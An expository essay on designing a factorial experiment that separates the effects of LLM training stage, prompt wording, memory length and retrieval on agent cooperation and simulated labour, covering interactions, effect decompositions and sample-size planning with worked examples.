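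Medical researchers sometimes use a factorial design on the assumption that the treatments don't interact. One trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks aspirin, streptokinase, both or neither, and used the results from every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. Researchers studying language-model agents can't make that assumption, because they need to test whether training and context interact.

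Such experiments are practical with language models. *EO-Agents* (2026) tested all eight ways of assigning two models to three roles in a system that proposes research ideas, using the same prompts and inputs each time. A partial comparison needs fewer runs but is harder to interpret. For example, *AgenticSTS* (2026) compared five versions of an agent with different prompts, skills and memories, but some neighbouring versions differ in several parts at once.

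### Four causes and 24 conditions

The experiment needs a base model, an SFT checkpoint and an RLHF checkpoint from one family. Of the seven families that Liu and colleagues tested, only Nemotron and InternLM2 have all three. InternLM2's developers published two similarly named base models, and the experiment should use the one that the SFT checkpoint was trained from, because the other had extra pretraining.

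Each checkpoint would do two tasks. In the first, three copies of the model would play the public goods game for 200 rounds, and the outcome would be the cooperation rate. In the second, 20 copies would run households in a simulated economy for 200 weeks, and the outcome would be the average hours worked.

| Cause | Settings | Public goods game | Simulated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | 3 | Base, SFT, RLHF | Base, SFT, RLHF |
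| Wording | 2 | "Participants" or "friends" | "A worker" or "a dedicated worker" |
| History length | 2 | Last 2 or last 40 rounds | Last 2 or last 40 weeks |
| Retrieval rule | 2 | 10 older rounds, chosen at random or by relevance | 10 older weeks, chosen at random or by relevance |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions for each task. The scaffold should retrieve memories only from events more than 40 rounds or weeks old, even when the prompt shows just the last 2. Otherwise, retrieval could restore history that the short setting is meant to leave out. The main results would therefore start at round 61, when the scaffold has at least 20 older rounds to choose from.

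Comparing the SFT and RLHF checkpoints shows how the developer's RLHF stage changed the model, but not whether human preferences caused the change, because this stage also involved new prompts and many more training steps. A team with enough computing power could train two models from the same SFT checkpoint, one on real human preferences and one on the same pairs of answers with the "preferred" answer picked at random. Any consistent difference between those models would come from what the annotators preferred.

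### Main effects and interactions

Let Y(s, p, h, r) be the average outcome over many runs with training stage s, prompt wording p, history length h and retrieval rule r. The effect of RLHF in one context is

Y(RLHF, p, h, r) − Y(SFT, p, h, r).

The eight contexts give eight such differences, and their average is the main effect of RLHF. The same calculation with the SFT and base checkpoints gives the effect of SFT. If RLHF gives a model a general tendency to cooperate, all eight differences should be positive and about the same size.

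An interaction is a difference between differences. For RLHF and history, it is

[Y(RLHF, p, 40, r) − Y(SFT, p, 40, r)] − [Y(RLHF, p, 2, r) − Y(SFT, p, 2, r)],

averaged over the four combinations of wording and retrieval rule. If this interaction itself changes with the wording, there is a three-way interaction between training, history and wording. As Walwyn and colleagues explain, the statistician Frank Yates divided the two-way difference by two, and many textbooks follow him. An interaction that one study reports as 10 points may therefore appear as 5 in another.

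These invented cooperation rates show how a main effect can mislead. The example leaves out the SFT checkpoint, wording and retrieval to stay small. "Aligned" means the checkpoint after RLHF.

| Checkpoint | 2 rounds shown | 40 rounds shown | Effect of the longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 54% | −1 point |
| Aligned | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| **Effect of training** | **+5 points** | **−14 points** | **Interaction: −19 points** |

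Training raises the cooperation rate by 5 points when the agents see a short history and lowers it by 14 points when they see a long one. The main effect of training is the average of the two, −4.5 points, which doesn't match the effect in either case.

The average also depends on the weight given to each situation. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines a main effect for any set of weights on the other causes. If 90% of the decisions in a planned simulation will involve a long history, the relevant average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−14) = −12.1 points.

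Some interactions disappear when the scale of measurement changes. Suppose training raises one cooperation rate from 10% to 20% and another from 50% to 69%. The effects are 10 and 19 percentage points, but the odds of cooperating multiply by about 2.25 in both cases. No change of scale can remove the interaction in the table, because the effect of training changes direction there.

### Dividing the change between causes

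In the example, cooperation falls by 15 points between the base model with a short history and the aligned model with a long one. How much of this fall comes from training and how much from memory depends on which of the two changes first.

| Order of changes | Credited to training | Credited to memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, then memory | +5 | −20 | −15 |
| Memory, then training | −14 | −1 | −15 |
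| Average of both orders | −4.5 | −10.5 | −15 |

Analysts in other fields have the same problem. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that when the inputs to a financial forecast are changed one at a time, their shares add up to the whole change in any order, but each input's share can vary greatly with the order. The usual solution is to average each input's share over all the orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members.

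The averages may look like measurements, but they include an arbitrary step. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends a split into three parts:

total change = training alone + memory alone + joint effect

−15 = 5 − 1 − 19.

Averaging over the orders gives each cause half of the joint effect, or −9.5 points. The total is then 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 for training and −1 − 9.5 = −10.5 for memory. The data don't support an equal split, because the joint effect appears only when both causes are present. Naszodi compares this to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the pleasure comes from the water.

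The average accounts for the whole change, treats the causes alike and doesn't depend on the order. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) describes how it follows from general principles of fair division. But fairness is an odd requirement for a causal explanation. A researcher who reported only that training was responsible for −4.5 of the −15 points would hide that training raised cooperation when the history was short.

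Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found such reversals in real data. They compared death rates among men and women in intensive care and asked how much of the gap came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. With women as the reference group, these differences raised men's death rate by 2.1 percentage points. With men as the reference group, they lowered it by 0.7 points, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They recommend reporting both directions, since averaging the two results hides their disagreement.

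In the long-history condition, the base model would have cooperated 14 points more than the aligned model, and a shorter history would raise the aligned model's cooperation by 20 points. Both figures are useful to someone running that simulation, and neither requires dividing the joint effect. They add up to 34, more than double the total fall, because each includes the whole joint effect. One could argue that training should come first because developers finish training a model before anyone shows it a history, and so attribute +5 points to training, but that figure doesn't show how much the two models differ when the history is long.

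### Making the conditions comparable

Chat formatting is the hardest thing to keep the same across training stages. Since a base model usually hasn't learned to use a chat template, all three checkpoints should do the tasks in plain text, with the same few examples of correctly formatted answers from an unrelated task. The SFT and RLHF checkpoints should also do the tasks in their chat template. If their choices differ greatly between the two formats, a plain-text comparison with the base model is weak evidence of how the trained models behave in normal use.

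The researchers also need to know whether each checkpoint understands the task. Before some decisions, they can ask the agent what it would earn if it contributed and the others did not, or how many hours it worked last week. They should report results for all runs, and separately for the runs with correct answers. The base model will probably make more mistakes, so discarding the runs with wrong answers would leave an unusual selection of its runs.

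Neutral action labels, such as "Circle" and "Square", prevent the checkpoints from responding to the word "Cooperate". The researchers should also randomize which label means cooperation and which option comes first. A model that always picks the first option will cooperate in every decision where cooperation is listed first and in none where it is listed second. Its average would be about 50%, so the researchers should report the results for each order separately.

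Randomizing the payoffs tests whether a checkpoint responds to the incentives. A three-player public goods game is a social dilemma when the multiplier is between 1 and 3, so the researchers can draw a new multiplier from this range for each run. They can also include games with a multiplier above 3, in which even a selfish player earns more by contributing. A checkpoint that contributes equally often in both kinds of game is probably not responding to the payoffs.

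Each wording should have many paraphrases, and every checkpoint should receive the same ones. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this grouping "blocking" and recommends analysing the differences within each group. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) used a statistical model that estimates the average effect of each prompt while allowing for variation between language models and users. Here, a similar statistical model would treat the paraphrases as the source of random variation and estimate the effects of training stage, wording, history and retrieval.

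Relevance scores must also come from the same separate model in every condition, so that the checkpoints don't select their own memories. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) compared agents this way, keeping the model that managed their memory fixed. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) went further and gave two models exactly the same stored memories for 143 tasks. One memory system worked best with Grok and another with Gemini, mainly because Gemini searched its memory several times more often. A test with only one of these models would not have revealed this interaction between model and memory.

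Prompt length is the other problem. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) gave three models no memory, a few recent events, retrieved events or the full record, and compared their behaviour with people's. Memory made the agents repeat their earlier decisions more often than people do, and the share of behavioural measures in the human range fell from 53% without memory to between 34% and 47% with it. But the prompts with more memory were also longer. In the proposed experiment, the short-history prompts could list the missing 38 rounds as "not shown" and add enough neutral text to match the length of the longer prompts. A separate set of runs could replace the events in a 40-round record without changing its length, as *The Memory Curse* did with longer records.

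### Stated and unstated costs of work

Hours worked need an extra control, because an agent may make its own assumptions about anything the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. As the price rose, the model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell, whereas demand among 991 people who answered similar questions fell.

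To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. Changing one number in the prompt had changed other parts of the imagined situation too. In an experiment with people, random assignment prevents this, because a participant's past doesn't depend on the price they are shown.

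If the prompt offers 25 dollars an hour instead of 20, the model may also portray a more senior worker who is used to long weeks. The extra hours would then be due partly to that worker's assumed career. Models from different training stages could also portray different workers, which would look like a difference in willingness to work.

The prompt should therefore include the cost of effort in half the runs and leave it out in the other half, as many simulations do. When the cost is included, the best choice under the earlier formula for a worker's utility is 40 hours at 20 dollars and 50 hours at 25 dollars. A checkpoint that chooses 48 and 60 hours acts as if the cost of effort were about one sixth lower than the stated one.

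If RLHF raises hours worked only when the cost of working is left out, it has probably changed what the model assumes about workers. If the increase is just as large when the cost is stated, the model is either overriding the preferences it was given or calculating badly, and the comprehension checks can help show which.

However, stating the cost can draw too much attention to it. Gui and Toubia point out that a detail in the prompt gets more attention than it would in real life, where shoppers often ignore a competitor's price. They suggest telling the model about the experiment instead, which improved the simulated demand curves in every model they tested. In the labour task, the prompt could explain that a random draw set the wage and that everything else about the job was the same for all workers. This explanation could also lead a model to give a textbook economist's answer, and post-training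 might make that more likely, so the researchers should run the task with and without it.

### Free play and fixed records

When agents play freely, their own choices produce the record, so the record is partly an effect of training. Training may also change how strongly an agent reacts to a given record. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for medical researchers, warns that when one variable both carries an effect and changes its size, analyzing the two roles separately gives inaccurate results.

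Researchers can solve this by saving the records from free play and giving each checkpoint both its own group's records and those of the other groups. Liu and colleagues swapped records this way between SFT and aligned checkpoints, and the new experiment would add the base model. The invented rates below extend the example with 40 rounds shown.

| Checkpoint that decides | Records from base games | Records from aligned games |
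|---|---|---|
| Base | 54% | 52% |
| Aligned | 50% | 40% |

The 54% and 40% match the results of free play, because each checkpoint is reading its own group's records. Training lowers cooperation by 14 points in free play. The difference shrinks to 4 points when both checkpoints read the base group's records, and to 12 when both read the aligned group's.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that divides the total effect without assigning the joint effect to either cause. Let Y(a, m) be the cooperation rate of checkpoint a when it reads record m. With the base group's records as the reference, the parts are as follows.

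| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with the record unchanged | Y(aligned, base record) − Y(base, base record) | 50 − 54 = −4 |
| The changed record, without training | Y(base, aligned record) − Y(base, base record) | 52 − 54 = −2 |
| Both together | The remainder of the total | −14 + 4 + 2 = −8 |

The full method has a fourth part, which is zero here because the reference is the record the base model produces by itself. In this example, most of the fall happens because training both creates a worse record and makes the agent react more strongly to it.

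Medical researchers can't observe a treated patient with the bodily changes that the same patient would have had without treatment, so they need strong assumptions to estimate these parts. A researcher working with language models can copy a record into another checkpoint's prompt. But the agent may find moves in the record that it would never have made, and it may continue the pattern just to be consistent. Each test also covers only one decision, so to learn whether a group can recover from a bad start, the researchers could begin new games from the same saved record and let each checkpoint play another 50 rounds.

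Free play shows how cooperative a society would be if it ran on a given checkpoint, which is useful for choosing a model for a simulation. Fixed records instead show whether training changed how the agent responds to the same events, which is closer to what people mean when they claim that RLHF made a model nicer.

### What counts as one observation

One public goods run with three players and 200 rounds produces 600 decisions, but treating them as 600 independent observations is a mistake, because the players react to each other. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research, where a simulation of a million packets is "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

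A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If the correlation between any two decisions in a run is ρ, then N decisions contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 600 decisions and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about 10. The safest approach, which Krishnamachari recommends, is to reduce each run to one number, such as its cooperation rate, and analyse those numbers. In the simulated economy, the 20 households share the same prices and wages, so the whole society counts as one observation. Decisions based on fixed records need similar treatment, since records from the same game resemble each other.

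Repeated runs must also be able to differ. Some researchers set a model's temperature to zero, so their runs may be nearly identical. *AgentCity* (2026) uses a low but positive temperature and counts the different outcomes of its ten repetitions. For the public goods game, comparing the full sequences of actions would be more informative, because two different games can end with the same result.

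### How many runs

The number of runs per condition depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. For an ordinary comparison of two conditions, it is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 10,

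n = 2 × 7.85 × 400 / 100 ≈ 63.

The researchers therefore need about 63 runs in each condition, or 1,512 runs of each task. In the public goods game, that means about 900,000 decisions, which is a lot but feasible with small open models. With five runs per condition, they could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which criticises earlier work for relying on single runs, used 30. With 30 runs and the same standard deviation, they could detect a difference of about 14 points.

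A factorial experiment needs fewer runs to estimate main effects because every run contributes to several comparisons. The SFT and RLHF checkpoints each appear in eight conditions, so eight runs per condition would give 64 runs for each checkpoint. Interactions require more runs because the researchers need 126 in each of the four groups they compare to detect a 10-point difference between two effects. Each group covers four conditions, so this takes about 32 runs per condition. With 63 runs per condition, they could also compare individual conditions.

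These numbers depend on the assumed standard deviation, which may differ between conditions. In *The Memory Curse*, repeated runs were mostly similar when agents saw 2 rounds, but their standard deviation reached 24 points when agents saw 80. At 24 points, the calculation gives about 90 runs per condition, so it makes sense to spend more of the budget on long histories.

A small pilot study would give better estimates, and the researchers could use it to test their analysis on simulated data. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) did this with 400 simulated experiments for each design it considered. A naive version of its main test would report a nonexistent effect about 20% of the time, compared with about 7% for another version.

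Starting matched runs from the same random seed may reduce the number needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that this helps in an economic simulation when the results of matched runs are positively correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, about 32 matched pairs would give the same precision as 63 unmatched runs per condition. But language-model agents may gain little from a shared seed, because two conversations can diverge completely after a single different word. Matching the payoffs and paraphrases will probably help more.

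Even thousands of runs on one family of models would measure the effect of RLHF only in that family. Estimating the average effect across families requires treating each family as one observation. In the public goods game with a long history, the change from the SFT model to the aligned model had a standard deviation of about 20 points across the seven families that Liu and colleagues tested. With that much variation, detecting an average change of 10 points would take about 33 families. The proposed experiment could show that RLHF made Nemotron or InternLM2 more cooperative, but testing whether RLHF does so in general would require many more published checkpoints.

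### Models without a public base version

Companies usually don't publish the base versions of their leading commercial models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) studied ten models through online services, and only one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model. For a closed model, researchers can run only the eight conditions that vary wording, history and retrieval.

Those conditions can still show how much the context matters, as Jeong's competitive instructions did for Claude Haiku. With all eight conditions, researchers could also learn whether friendly wording protects cooperation from the effects of a long history, or whether relevant memories do more harm than random ones. But they could not learn how training contributed to these effects. If friendly wording raises a closed model's cooperation by 60 points, its base model might respond the same way or not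 at all.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but customers can't remove the company's earlier training. Comparing successive releases doesn't solve the problem either, because the company may have changed the pretraining, the examples and the rewards at the same time. An open base model of a similar size is also a poor substitute, because the base models in Liu and colleagues' study differed so much from each other.

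Even the context is only partly under the researchers' control. The company that provides the model may add instructions, store information from earlier conversations or update the model during the study. To avoid such updates, Gui and Toubia used one dated version of GPT-4o mini for all their simulations. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* covers the exact prompts and any memory kept between sessions, so that other researchers can reproduce at least the visible part of the context.

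A developer that has kept its base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints, which outside researchers lack, could run all 24 conditions and publish every result without releasing any weights.
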